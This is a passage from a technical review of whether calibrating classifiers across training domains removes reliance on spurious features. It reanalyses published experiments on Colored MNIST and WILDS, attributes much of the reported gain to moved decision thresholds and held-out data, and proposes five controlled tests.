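Binning can also make the estimated calibration error too low, because outputs that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the binned ECE can be too high or too low, depending on the number of examples and bins, and that adding bins doesn't always help. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that fewer bins make the estimate more stable but let more of these errors cancel. Bins with equal numbers of examples tend to give less biased estimates than bins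 of equal width.

*V-ECE* (2026) analyses an alternative method that fits a recalibration curve on separate data. For the usual ECE with two classes, the curve only has to show whether each output is too high or too low. If the curve gets the direction wrong, it adds bias in proportion to how miscalibrated the classifier is at that output, so there is no bias when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

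No method can measure or guarantee calibration from finite data without assumptions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of the ECE from a finite sample for every distribution. If a model gives each patient a slightly different output, such as 0.7314 or 0.7315, each output comes with only one label, which can't show whether the probability was right. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves that a training algorithm that guarantees a low ECE for every distribution is limited in how many different values its outputs can effectively take. Rounding the outputs to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.1, makes the problem manageable. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), an estimate with $B$ bins and accuracy $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$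 examples.

The number of held-out examples needed to expose a spurious feature depends on how much the domains differ. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, the earlier classifier that follows colour has a calibration gap of 0.05, and about 460 held-out examples per domain make that gap three times its standard error. At 90% and 89%, the gap is 0.005 and the number rises to about 34,000. These figures apply to testing one given classifier, but training searches through many, and some will look calibrated by luck.

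### How many examples learning requires

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, order $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration with error $\varepsilon$ when the number of groups can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Calibration on the whole population needs only order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 8,000 examples compared with 400.

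With a fixed number of groups, such as a developer's four or five hospitals, the number of samples needed returns to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof uses a predictor that identifies which groups a patient belongs to and outputs the average rate for that combination. With hospitals as groups, it would give every patient in a hospital the same probability of illness. This predictor is calibrated in every training hospital, but it cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones and has no sensible output for a new hospital. The theorem therefore shows that this many samples are enough to learn calibration, but not that they are enough to learn a useful classifier free of spurious features.

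There can also be too many groups to list, such as all those that small decision trees could define from patients' records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that can search such a family only by calling a subroutine that returns the group that best fits some weighted data. The paper's algorithm needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension. A learner with unlimited computing time needs about $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, again ignoring constants, these are 160,000 and 16,000 examples.

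Okoroafor also proves that for some families, learning a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor. That difficulty doesn't arise with a short list of hospitals, because one can measure the calibration error in each. However, the groups in these theorems depend only on the input, so the theorems have the same limitation as the audits of Błasiok and colleagues, which is that a predictor may pass by inferring the hospital from the input.

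## What produced the accuracy gains in the experiments

Wald and colleagues tested multi-domain calibration on Colored MNIST and on datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. Accuracy in unseen domains rose in most comparisons, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. But the methods that improved calibration also moved decision thresholds, added layers or gave the network fresh data, and each of these changes can raise accuracy by itself.

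### Choosing among networks on Colored MNIST

The simplest use of calibration is to choose among trained networks without changing them. A developer trains many networks, discards those whose accuracy on held-out data from the training domains is below some minimum, and keeps the one with the lowest ECE averaged over those domains. Wald and colleagues tried this with 300 networks, 100 each from ERM, IRM and CLOvE, with varied training settings. The average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty measured on the same held-out data. The network with the highest validation accuracy had a test accuracy of 11%, while the one chosen by ECE reached about 65%.

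Selecting networks by ECE worked only when the minimum accuracy required of them was below 75%. A network that ignores colour can't exceed 75%, so a higher minimum leaves only networks that use colour. With no minimum, selection could pick a network that outputs 0.5 for every image. Setting the minimum therefore requires knowing how accurate the best invariant classifier can be, which is known to whoever built this dataset but not to anyone working with chest X-rays.

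This experiment can't show how calibration affects a network, because the networks were already trained when their ECE was computed. Two hundred of them had been trained with a penalty meant to make them invariant, and the ones with low ECE may simply be those where the penalty worked. We would expect this if calibration only measures invariance.

The correlation is also stronger than differences in colour use alone would produce. A well-fitted network that follows only colour has an average ECE of 0.05, while one that uses only shape but has memorised the noisy training labels might be overconfident, with an ECE of 0.20. Ranking by ECE would put the colour network first. The correlation of −0.92 therefore suggests that, among the 300 networks, those relying on shape were seldom very overconfident. The IRMv1 and CLOvE penalties could both cause this, since they affect both confidence and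 invariance. But Wald and colleagues report the correlation for every training method, including ERM, where differences in overfitting are a more likely cause.

*Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, removes some of these complications. Liu trained 400 small neural networks on each of three simulated datasets, with identical settings but different random starting weights. As in Theorem 1 of Wald and colleagues, the spurious features are Gaussian given the label, and their means and covariances vary randomly between domains. The last column adjusts for accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

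| Training domains | Spurious features | Domains that Theorem 1 needs | Correlation of OOD accuracy with validation accuracy | With average ECE | With average ECE, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.37 | −0.84 | −0.82 |
| 7 | 5 | 11 | 0.37 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 7 | 15 | 0.31 | −0.70 | −0.71 |

Learning rate, network size and regularisation can't explain these correlations, because they never varied. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, since the first hidden layer has only two neurons and each domain has 5,000 examples. Most likely, the random initialisation determines which features those two neurons learn, and this affects both calibration and OOD accuracy. Average ECE was a useful predictor of OOD accuracy even though there were too few domains for the theorem to apply and the theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks. Wenzel and colleagues, who measured calibration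 on a single training domain, found it a poor predictor of OOD accuracy.

### Gains on the WILDS datasets

On WILDS, Wald and colleagues modified classifiers instead of choosing among them. They took networks trained with ERM, IRM, DeepCORAL (which aligns feature statistics across domains) or GroupDRO (which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss) and calibrated each one in three ways.

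Naive recalibration pools the held-out data from all training domains and fits isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the output that is closest to the labels in squared error. Robust recalibration looks for the function with the lowest error in the worst domain:

$$\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_e\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f(x_{e,i}))-y_{e,i}\bigr)^2 .$$

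Squared error depends on both calibration and how hard the domain is, so a hospital with blurry images can determine the result even if the network is already well calibrated there. CLOvE, the third method, trains new top layers with a calibration penalty.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over four runs. The FMoW task is to recognise land use in satellite images, and the figure is for the worst unseen region. The Camelyon17 figure is for an unseen hospital. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the figure is for the worst group. These groups also occur in the training data, so CivilComments tests whether a classifier neglects some groups, not whether it works in a new domain.

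| Dataset | Trained with | Original | Naive recalibration | Robust recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | ERM | 32.6 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 3.5 | 44.2 ± 1.8 |
| FMoW | DeepCORAL | 31.7 ± 1.0 | 31.8 ± 1.0 | 33.9 ± 1.6 | 40.1 ± 0.9 |
| FMoW | IRM | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 1.4 |
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 66.7 ± 14.4 | 71.2 ± 8.9 | 71.2 ± 8.6 | 75.8 ± 4.9 |
| Camelyon17 | DeepCORAL | 72.4 ± 4.4 | 76.0 ± 5.4 | 76.8 ± 6.5 | 80.0 ± 3.9 |
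| Camelyon17 | IRM | 70.9 ± 6.8 | 73.3 ± 6.6 | 73.4 ± 6.9 | 74.0 ± 6.1 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7 ± 2.6 | 77.0 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.8 | 80.4 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments | IRM | 40.6 ± 16.0 | 69.0 ± 1.3 | 68.9 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 2.0 |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 71.7 ± 0.7 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 78.5 ± 0.8 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |

For ERM networks, the gains from CLOvE on FMoW and CivilComments are about ten times their standard errors. The 9.1-point gain on Camelyon17 is much less certain, with a standard error of about 7.6 points if we treat the original and calibrated runs as independent. Each calibrated network started from one of the originals, so comparing them in pairs might give a more precise estimate.

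Wald and colleagues also changed the WILDS data splits, where they could, to get a validation set that covers several domains. Their scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with the scores that other researchers report on WILDS.

### Recalibration moves the threshold

In a task with two classes, neither form of recalibration can give a network better features. The recalibrated classifier predicts a positive label when $z(f(x))$ exceeds one half. Since $z$ never decreases, this happens for exactly those inputs whose original output is above some cut-off $t$:

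$$z(f(x))>\tfrac12\iff f(x)>t .$$

Leaving the outputs unchanged and moving the cut-off from 0.5 to $t$ would have given the same decisions, except possibly for outputs exactly at the cut-off. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring outputs the same value, but it otherwise keeps the inputs in the same order. The rises from 66.7% to 71.2% on Camelyon17 and from 63.7% to 77.0% on CivilComments therefore came from a different threshold, not from dropping a feature. The same is true of robust recalibration on these two datasets.

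Changing the threshold can change how often a spurious feature affects a decision. If a score gives more weight to shape than to colour, one threshold may separate the shapes perfectly, while at another some decisions depend on colour. But the original score could already separate the shapes, so any method that found the right threshold would have produced the same gain.

A simple model shows how much the cut-off can affect accuracy at a new hospital. Suppose half the tissue patches contain a tumour, and scores for each class are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue. With a cut-off of zero, accuracy is 84%. At a new hospital, a paler stain lowers every score by 1, and accuracy falls to 74%. Moving the cut-off to −0.4 raises it to 80%, even though the stain still lowers every score by 1. Recalibrating on the old hospitals' data would have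 this effect only if held-out patches from those hospitals also needed a lower cut-off. This could happen if the network memorised individual tumours in its training data and then missed tumours on new slides.

Wald and colleagues observe that when recalibration failed to raise OOD accuracy, it had often also done little to improve calibration in the training domains. They take this as support for a link between calibration and OOD accuracy. A simpler explanation is that recalibration changes accuracy by moving the threshold. A fitted function close to the identity barely changes either the threshold or the calibration error, so neither accuracy nor calibration improves much.

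### Why the worst group gains so much

CivilComments is especially sensitive to the threshold because of how the benchmark defines its groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes the standard protocol, which pairs each of eight identities mentioned in comments with each of the two labels. One group might contain only toxic comments that mention Christians. Accuracy in that group is the share of its comments that score above the threshold, so lowering the threshold can only raise it. The non-toxic groups lose accuracy at the same time, but their accuracy is usually higher to begin with.

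Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and the scores follow the same two normal distributions as in the tissue example. The calibrated classifier predicts "toxic" for scores above 1.10, the score at which a comment is equally likely to be toxic or not.

| Cut-off | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (calibrated) | 93% | 46% | 98% |
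| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

In this example, the worst group's accuracy is 46% with perfect calibration and nearly twice that with a miscalibrated cut-off. Calibration itself is therefore a doubtful explanation for the large gains on CivilComments. Recalibration could have helped toxic groups only if the original network's outputs were too low for toxic comments, or if the recalibration data contained a larger share of toxic comments than the training data. Wald and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy for this dataset, so their results don't show how much accuracy the other groups lost.

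### Tasks without a single threshold

FMoW has many classes, so the argument is different there. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every class's probability doesn't change which class is most probable, so it can't change accuracy. Apart from any effect of ties, the 4.6 points that robust recalibration added for ERM must therefore come from an adjustment that treats classes differently. Such an adjustment makes the classifier more likely to predict some classes and less likely to predict others, much as a set of thresholds would, and it doesn't require new features either. Naive recalibration added only 0.5 points, far less than the spread between runs.

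The task in PovertyMap, the fourth dataset, is to predict a wealth index from satellite images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values in unseen countries. Wald and colleagues tested only recalibration here, because CLOvE as they define it doesn't apply to this task. For networks trained with ERM and DeepCORAL, recalibration changed the correlation by at most 0.005, which is within the spread. For IRM, naive recalibration raised the average correlation from 0.735 to 0.812 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.117 to 0.016. Recalibrating with an increasing function can't change which of two places is predicted to be richer, but it can raise the correlation by straightening a curved relation between predictions and wealth or by pulling in extreme predictions. The large initial spread suggests that a few bad runs had these problems.

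Calibration in an unseen domain can also improve with no change in accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common form of post-hoc recalibration, divides all of a network's class scores by the same positive number before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the network's decisions stay the same. Some methods use several training domains to recalibrate a fixed classifier for domains it has not seen. Their success shows that calibration can transfer to a new domain, but not that the classifier has become more accurate or less dependent on spurious features.

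### Recalibration on simulated data

Liu also tested naive recalibration on seven kinds of classifier, each on 200 simulated datasets. Every dataset had four stable features and four spurious ones, and was split into four training domains and four test domains with 6,000 examples in each domain. The table gives the average change after recalibration. AUC measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones.

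| Classifier | Change in OOD accuracy (points) | Change in OOD AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +3.2 | +0.038 |
| Linear support vector machine | +2.1 | +0.024 |
| Neural network | +1.5 | +0.019 |
| Random forest | +1.0 | +0.007 |
| Decision tree | +0.9 | +0.010 |
| AdaBoost | +0.5 | +0.003 |
| Naive Bayes | +0.1 | −0.0003 |

The changes for random forests, decision trees and naive Bayes were not statistically significant. Liu says the theory of Wald and colleagues requires about as many domains as spurious features, but their Theorem 1 requires more than twice as many, or at least nine training domains for four spurious features. It therefore gives no reason to expect a gain with four domains. Liu also points out that recalibrating on pooled data doesn't guarantee calibration in each domain.

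AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and an increasing function preserves that order, so recalibration should change AUC only through ties. Ties are unlikely to explain a rise as large as 0.038, but the procedure may also have retrained the classifiers, which could. Liu used the CalibratedClassifierCV routine from the scikit-learn software library. By default, it trains new copies of the classifier on different parts of the data, recalibrates each on the part it left out, and averages the results. It can also recalibrate a finished classifier without retraining it, and Liu does not state which mode the experiment used.

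Retraining would change little for logistic regression, however, since thousands of examples are already enough to estimate its few weights precisely. The close match between the two columns suggests that AUC may have been computed from the final yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores. Computed this way, AUC is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, which equals overall accuracy when there are equal numbers of each. The AUC gains would then reflect a moved threshold, just as the accuracy gains do.

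In a further experiment, Liu added training domains one at a time, up to ten, and recalibrated the classifiers at each step. OOD accuracy rose with the number of domains, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92 for six of the classifiers and 0.37 for AdaBoost. Adding the same amount of data from a single domain had no consistent effect, and accuracy tended to fall for logistic regression and neural networks. The variety of domains therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data. But Liu recalibrated the classifiers in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that calibration contributed anything. Ordinary training could produce the same pattern, because if a spurious feature is associated with a positive label in some domains and a negative one in others, pooling many domains weakens its average relation to the label, and ERM gives it less weight.

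### The new layers that CLOvE trains

CLOvE's new layers can recombine the network's internal features, so they can change how inputs are ranked as well as move the threshold. But for ERM networks, naive recalibration alone achieved half of CLOvE's gain on Camelyon17 and 80% of it on CivilComments. For IRM networks on CivilComments, it did slightly better than CLOvE. On FMoW, however, CLOvE beat robust recalibration by about 7 points on average.

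The remaining gain could have several causes, because Wald and colleagues made three changes at once. They gave the network new top layers, trained these on held-out data from several domains, and added the calibration penalty to the ordinary loss. They report results for the original networks and the two forms of recalibration, but not for the same new layers trained on the same data without the penalty. Naive recalibration also used held-out data, but only to fit a single function of the network's output.

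Held-out data matter most when a network has memorised its training set. The features of memorised images may separate the classes perfectly, so the final layers cannot learn from those images which features also work on new ones. Features that only identify individual training examples do not help to classify held-out images, so training on held-out images with an ordinary loss is enough to reduce the weight on those features.

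In the Two-Bit problem, by contrast, fresh data would not be enough. If colour also agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the held-out data, ordinary training produces the same classifier, which is again wrong 90% of the time at test. A calibration penalty would rule out that classifier. Whether the penalty was necessary on Camelyon17 or FMoW therefore depends on whether the original networks failed because they memorised the training data or because they relied on a spurious feature that also predicts the label in held-out data.

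### Retraining without a calibration penalty

Kirichenko and colleagues obtained gains of similar size without any calibration penalty. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, takes a network trained with ERM and replaces its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. In the Waterbirds data, for example, the set contains as many waterbirds over land as over water. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They also add a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features toward zero.

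The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, followed by the average accuracy, both in per cent. In CelebA, the model sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence in a pair contradicts or follows from the other.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | New last layer | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
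| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

On CivilComments, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, while CLOvE raised it by 16.7 points in Wald and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the starting points and data splits differ, but a gain of this size doesn't require a calibration penalty.

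The method works because ERM networks often learn the stable features even when their predictions rely on the spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. In another test, each image had an easy digit in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. For two of the three kinds of object, a logistic regression on the networks' internal features could still identify the object with high accuracy. For the hardest kind, photographs of cars and trucks, it could not do so reliably, but it could when the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images.

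Held-out data were important too. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they fitted the last layer on data the network had already trained on. This supports the suspicion that some of CLOvE's gain came from using held-out data.

Unlike retraining on fresh data alone, however, balancing the groups removes the correlation between colour and label in the Two-Bit problem, as random recolouring would, so ordinary loss leads to the shape classifier. But balancing requires knowing the spurious feature of each held-out example, while CLOvE requires knowing only the domain. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work that retrains the last layer without balanced groups, by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

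Some of these gains may also come from moving the threshold. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, compared with half in the balanced data. This change alone multiplies the odds of predicting "blond" by almost six, which helps the worst group, blond men, even if the model relies on gender as much as before. The fall in average accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments is consistent with a moved threshold. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Higher worst-group accuracy, including CLOvE's gain on CivilComments, is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a spurious feature.

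Retraining only the top of a network also has limits. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. This rose to 34.0% when its last layer was replaced with one trained on images with scrambled textures, and a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. When Wald and colleagues applied CLOvE to WILDS, they also left the lower layers unchanged, so CLOvE could use only the features the original network had learned.

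### Comparisons on the same training data

In one experiment, Wald and colleagues made colour the stable feature of Colored MNIST. This avoids the problem of the new layers, because the CLOvE and IRMv1 networks had the same training data. Additional data therefore can't explain why CLOvE approached the best invariant classifier more reliably, so this is better evidence for an effect of the penalty than any of the WILDS results. But the experiment compares two penalties for invariance, in a setting designed to reproduce a known failure of IRMv1. It shows that CLOvE can be the better way to obtain an invariant classifier, but it doesn't show that calibration helps apart from invariance.

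Wu and colleagues, a different team, compared the methods in regression experiments and got mixed results. When they chose settings using data from the training domains, CLOvE did better than ERM on incomes but slightly worse on satellite images. IRM, which has no calibration penalty, achieved about two thirds of CLOvE's improvement on incomes.

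## Experiments that would separate the three explanations

The WILDS results do not show what caused the accuracy gains, because the methods changed several things at once. The five experiments below try to change one thing at a time. They are original proposals, although some published studies resemble parts of them. Each experiment measures how much a model relies on the spurious feature, because accuracy in unseen domains can change for other reasons.

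### Measuring spurious dependence directly

To measure a model's dependence on a spurious feature, one edits only that feature and compares the model's outputs before and after. On Colored MNIST the edit recolours a digit, and on Waterbirds it moves a bird to another background. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which studies language models that simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, uses both the flip rate, which is the share of examples whose predicted label changes, and the average absolute change in the probability of the originally predicted class. In the Two-Bit problem, recolouring flips every decision of the ERM classifier and changes its output by 0.60, but has no effect on the classifier that uses only shape.

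Both summaries can mislead when the experiment involves recalibration. Moving the decision threshold changes the flip rate, and pulling all outputs towards 0.5 shrinks the changes in probability. A third measure is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative image, whose order by score reverses when one of the two images is recoloured. It avoids both problems because applying any strictly increasing function to all the outputs leaves it unchanged.

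Edits can also disturb a model by accident, for instance by leaving a visible edge around a pasted bird. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, correct for this by subtracting the error under a control edit. They tested models that answer questions about images, such as whether a kitchen contains a fork. They erased the object but left the scene that suggests it, then subtracted the model's error on an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Reliance measured this way on 100 images predicted which models made mistakes on unedited photographs. Across nine models not used to design the score, reliance on text in the image had a rank correlation of 0.93 with being misled by real stickers.

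The experimenter may not know which feature is spurious. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) generates altered images that flip a model's prediction, so the experimenter can check whether the object changed or something irrelevant did. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) builds images by setting each factor independently. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) uses an easier first step, taking real examples where a cue is present but the label contradicts the cue's usual label. If the model predicts the usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, *UNMASK* then tests the cue with edited text.

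OOD accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements because it mixes several quantities. Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error in a new domain as

$$\text{error}=\text{source error}+\text{reliance}\times\text{shift},$$

where the shift is the share of questions on which the cue misleads. Suppose one model has a source error of 0.10 and no reliance, and another has a source error of 0.05 and a reliance of 0.5. When the cue misleads on 10% of questions, both have an error of 0.10. When it misleads on half of them, their errors are 0.10 and 0.30. Accuracy can also fall in a new domain for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as noisier recordings. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns detectors of fake speech, therefore calls for interventions that change the cue and preserve everything else.

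Under one condition it is possible to say exactly how much of the error comes from the spurious feature. Let $\bar f$ be the output averaged over the spurious feature with the stable features held fixed. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows that

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-Y)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar f)^2]$$

if, in the test domain, the spurious feature carries no information about the label beyond what the stable features give. The last term is the error due to spurious dependence. If colour is random at test in the Two-Bit problem, the ERM classifier has a squared error of 0.288, of which 0.089 comes from its response to colour. The formula fails for the usual test domain, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time and so is still informative.

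### Test 1: recalibrate a finished model in each domain

Researchers could recalibrate a trained network by fitting a separate increasing function to its outputs in each training domain, using held-out data. They could then edit the spurious feature and measure the response before and after recalibration.

The result can be calculated directly for the Two-Bit problem, where the ERM classifier outputs 0.94, 0.65, 0.35 or 0.06, depending on the two bits. Replacing these outputs with 0.96, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.04 in one training domain, and with 0.92, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.08 in the other, calibrates the classifier perfectly in both, but changing a digit's colour still flips every decision.

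This outcome is consistent with all three explanations. Even on the causal view, calibration constrains the features only when a single function of the input must be calibrated in every domain, and using a separate function for each domain removes that constraint. The test would therefore refute only the stronger claim that good calibration in a trained model is enough to protect it from distribution shift. The test is still useful as a control. If the domains' functions are averaged and applied in an unseen domain, any rise in accuracy measures the gain from moving the decision threshold while the model's dependence on spurious features stays the same.

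The closest published study, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026), seems at first to contradict this prediction. Kina and Petersen recalibrated networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain, and the networks had learned to rely on it. The test included "misaligned" cases, which were patients with a collapsed lung but no drain and patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. Recalibration raised the AUC on these cases from 0.23 to 0.73 without retraining the networks. On the remaining cases, where the drain's presence or absence matches the diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73.

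Kina and Petersen's recalibration differs from test 1 in two ways. They fitted one function for patients with a drain and another for patients without, so the spurious feature defines the groups. They also weighted the data as if illness were equally common in both groups. In the Two-Bit problem, the same procedure divides the odds of a positive label by 5.67 for one colour and multiplies them by 5.67 for the other. That turns 0.94 into 0.75 and 0.65 into 0.25, exactly the outputs of the shape classifier. But the procedure requires the colour of every new image, just as Kina and Petersen's requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain.

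Without the reweighting, calibrating each group would preserve the shortcut. The ERM classifier uses colour correctly in the pooled data, so it is already calibrated there among images of each colour.

### Test 2: distort the confidences of a model that ignores the spurious feature

This test reverses test 1 by changing calibration in a model known to have no spurious dependence. For example, one could train a network on greyscale digits and triple the log-odds of every output. This raises the calibration error but changes no decision, so accuracy stays the same in every domain.

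The result is again certain in advance, since the shape classifier with outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 already showed that OOD accuracy doesn't require calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma make the same point with a model whose outputs are off by 0.1 in all domains. Wald and colleagues also allow for this in their selection procedure by recalibrating every candidate network before comparing ECEs. They call this step crucial because a badly miscalibrated model may become well calibrated afterwards. They therefore compare only the miscalibration that one increasing function cannot remove.

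A more informative version would train one set of networks with CLOvE and another with a penalty that only compares domains. The second penalty would increase with differences between domains in the share of positive labels at the same output, whether or not the output matches that share. If calibration only measures invariance, both penalties should reduce spurious dependence equally once they achieve the same invariance. If CLOvE reduced it more, that would suggest that calibration itself helps, perhaps by preventing overconfidence during training. In the Two-Bit problem, theory predicts no difference, because the shape classifier has the lowest loss among the classifiers that satisfy either penalty exactly.

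### Test 3: shuffle the domain labels

One experiment is to assign the domain labels at random before training with the calibration penalty. This removes the information about where each image came from but keeps the network, the images, the number of penalty terms and the amount of held-out data the same. Suppose colour agrees with the class label for 90% of images in one domain and 80% in another of equal size. After shuffling, the agreement is about 85% in both, so a classifier that follows colour with 85% confidence satisfies the penalty in both.

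Any gain that remains after the shuffle must come from something other than differences between domains, such as regularisation or the extra data. The common-cause view predicts that most of the gain will remain. The other two views predict that the gain will disappear, so test 3 can't distinguish between them.

Hospitals may also differ in their share of ill patients, and a simple shuffle would remove that difference too. Shuffling the hospital labels separately among ill and healthy patients preserves each hospital's share of ill patients. Shuffling only some of the examples is a further check, because an effect that depends on domain differences should weaken as more examples are shuffled. For example, randomly reassigning half the examples reduces the difference in colour agreement from 10 percentage points to 5.

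Work on methods without a calibration penalty suggests that the true domain labels aren't always the most useful ones. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) groups images by style and gets better accuracy on PACS with these inferred domains than with the original ones. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) drops the medical-centre labels and treats each image as its own domain, since images from one centre can differ in style. If shuffling the domain labels makes no difference, the reason may be that the spurious feature doesn't vary between the official domains. The test should therefore start with Colored MNIST, where the experimenter controls how the domains differ.

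A few correct domain labels may be enough to produce a gain. On Waterbirds, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) adjusted ordinary networks using domain labels for only 10% of the training examples and raised worst-group accuracy by 10.5 points to 73.4%. The main comparison should therefore be with fully shuffled labels.

### Test 4: train the same head with different losses

CLOvE's gains on WILDS came from new top layers, often called a head, trained on held-out data. Test 4 keeps the head and the data fixed and trains with

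1. the ordinary loss,
2. the ordinary loss plus a calibration penalty on the pooled data,
3. the ordinary loss plus a calibration penalty in each domain,
4. the ordinary loss plus an invariance penalty that ignores calibration, such as IRMv1.

If extra data explain the gains, all four versions should improve on the original network by the same amount. If the penalty works by reducing overconfidence, the pooled version should do as well as the per-domain one. If the causal view is right, only penalties that compare or calibrate individual domains should reduce spurious dependence. Comparing the third and fourth versions at equal levels of invariance, measured on new data from the training domains, would separate this view from the measurement view.

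The pooled and per-domain penalties need to be equally strong, but CLOvE's formula doesn't ensure this. Its self-pairs, the terms that pair an image with itself, act like an extra squared-error loss. If a batch of 64 images contains 16 from each of four hospitals, the self-pairs count 16 times as much in the sum of four per-domain penalties as in one pooled penalty. The per-domain version might then perform better only because it has more regularisation. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this extra loss, and averaging the per-domain penalties instead of summing them keeps their scale similar to that of the pooled penalty.

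Training the same layers in every version is also important. *Belief-Sim* reports a case in which removing a shortcut changed 11% of a language model's answers when all its layers had been trained, but none when only the head had been trained.

Four runs per method, the number Wald and colleagues used, would probably be too few. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, about what CLOvE had on Camelyon17, each version would need around 44 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Starting all four versions from the same trained network and comparing them in pairs should reduce the number of runs needed.

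Kina and Petersen similarly compared several methods on one task. On a score that combines the AUC for the two kinds of case, recalibrating an ordinary network by drain group gave 0.73, and retraining the last layer on balanced data gave 0.56. This shows that recalibration can outperform retraining the last layer when the method is given the spurious feature, but they did not test per-domain calibration.

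### Test 5: vary the number of domains

If calibration across domains removes spurious features by ruling out every solution that uses them, a model's dependence on those features should drop abruptly once there are enough domains. There is no reason to expect such a threshold if calibration and generalisation only share a common cause.

Example 3 in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) is a simulated problem that suits this test. It has five stable features with a weak signal and five spurious features with a strong one. The averages of the spurious features vary at random between domains, but all features are equally noisy everywhere. A linear classifier can therefore be calibrated in every domain only if its weights on the spurious features give the same average score in each. Every domain after the first rules out one direction in the space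 of spurious features.

For $k$ domains and $d$ spurious features, a calibrated classifier can still use a spurious signal whose squared strength averages $(d-k+1)/k$, reaching zero at $k=d+1$. Averaging the spurious signals over the domains, much as pooling the data does, leaves a squared strength of $d/k$. The stable signal has a squared strength of 0.05 throughout.

| Training domains | Spurious signal a calibrated classifier can use | Average spurious signal in pooled data |
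|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
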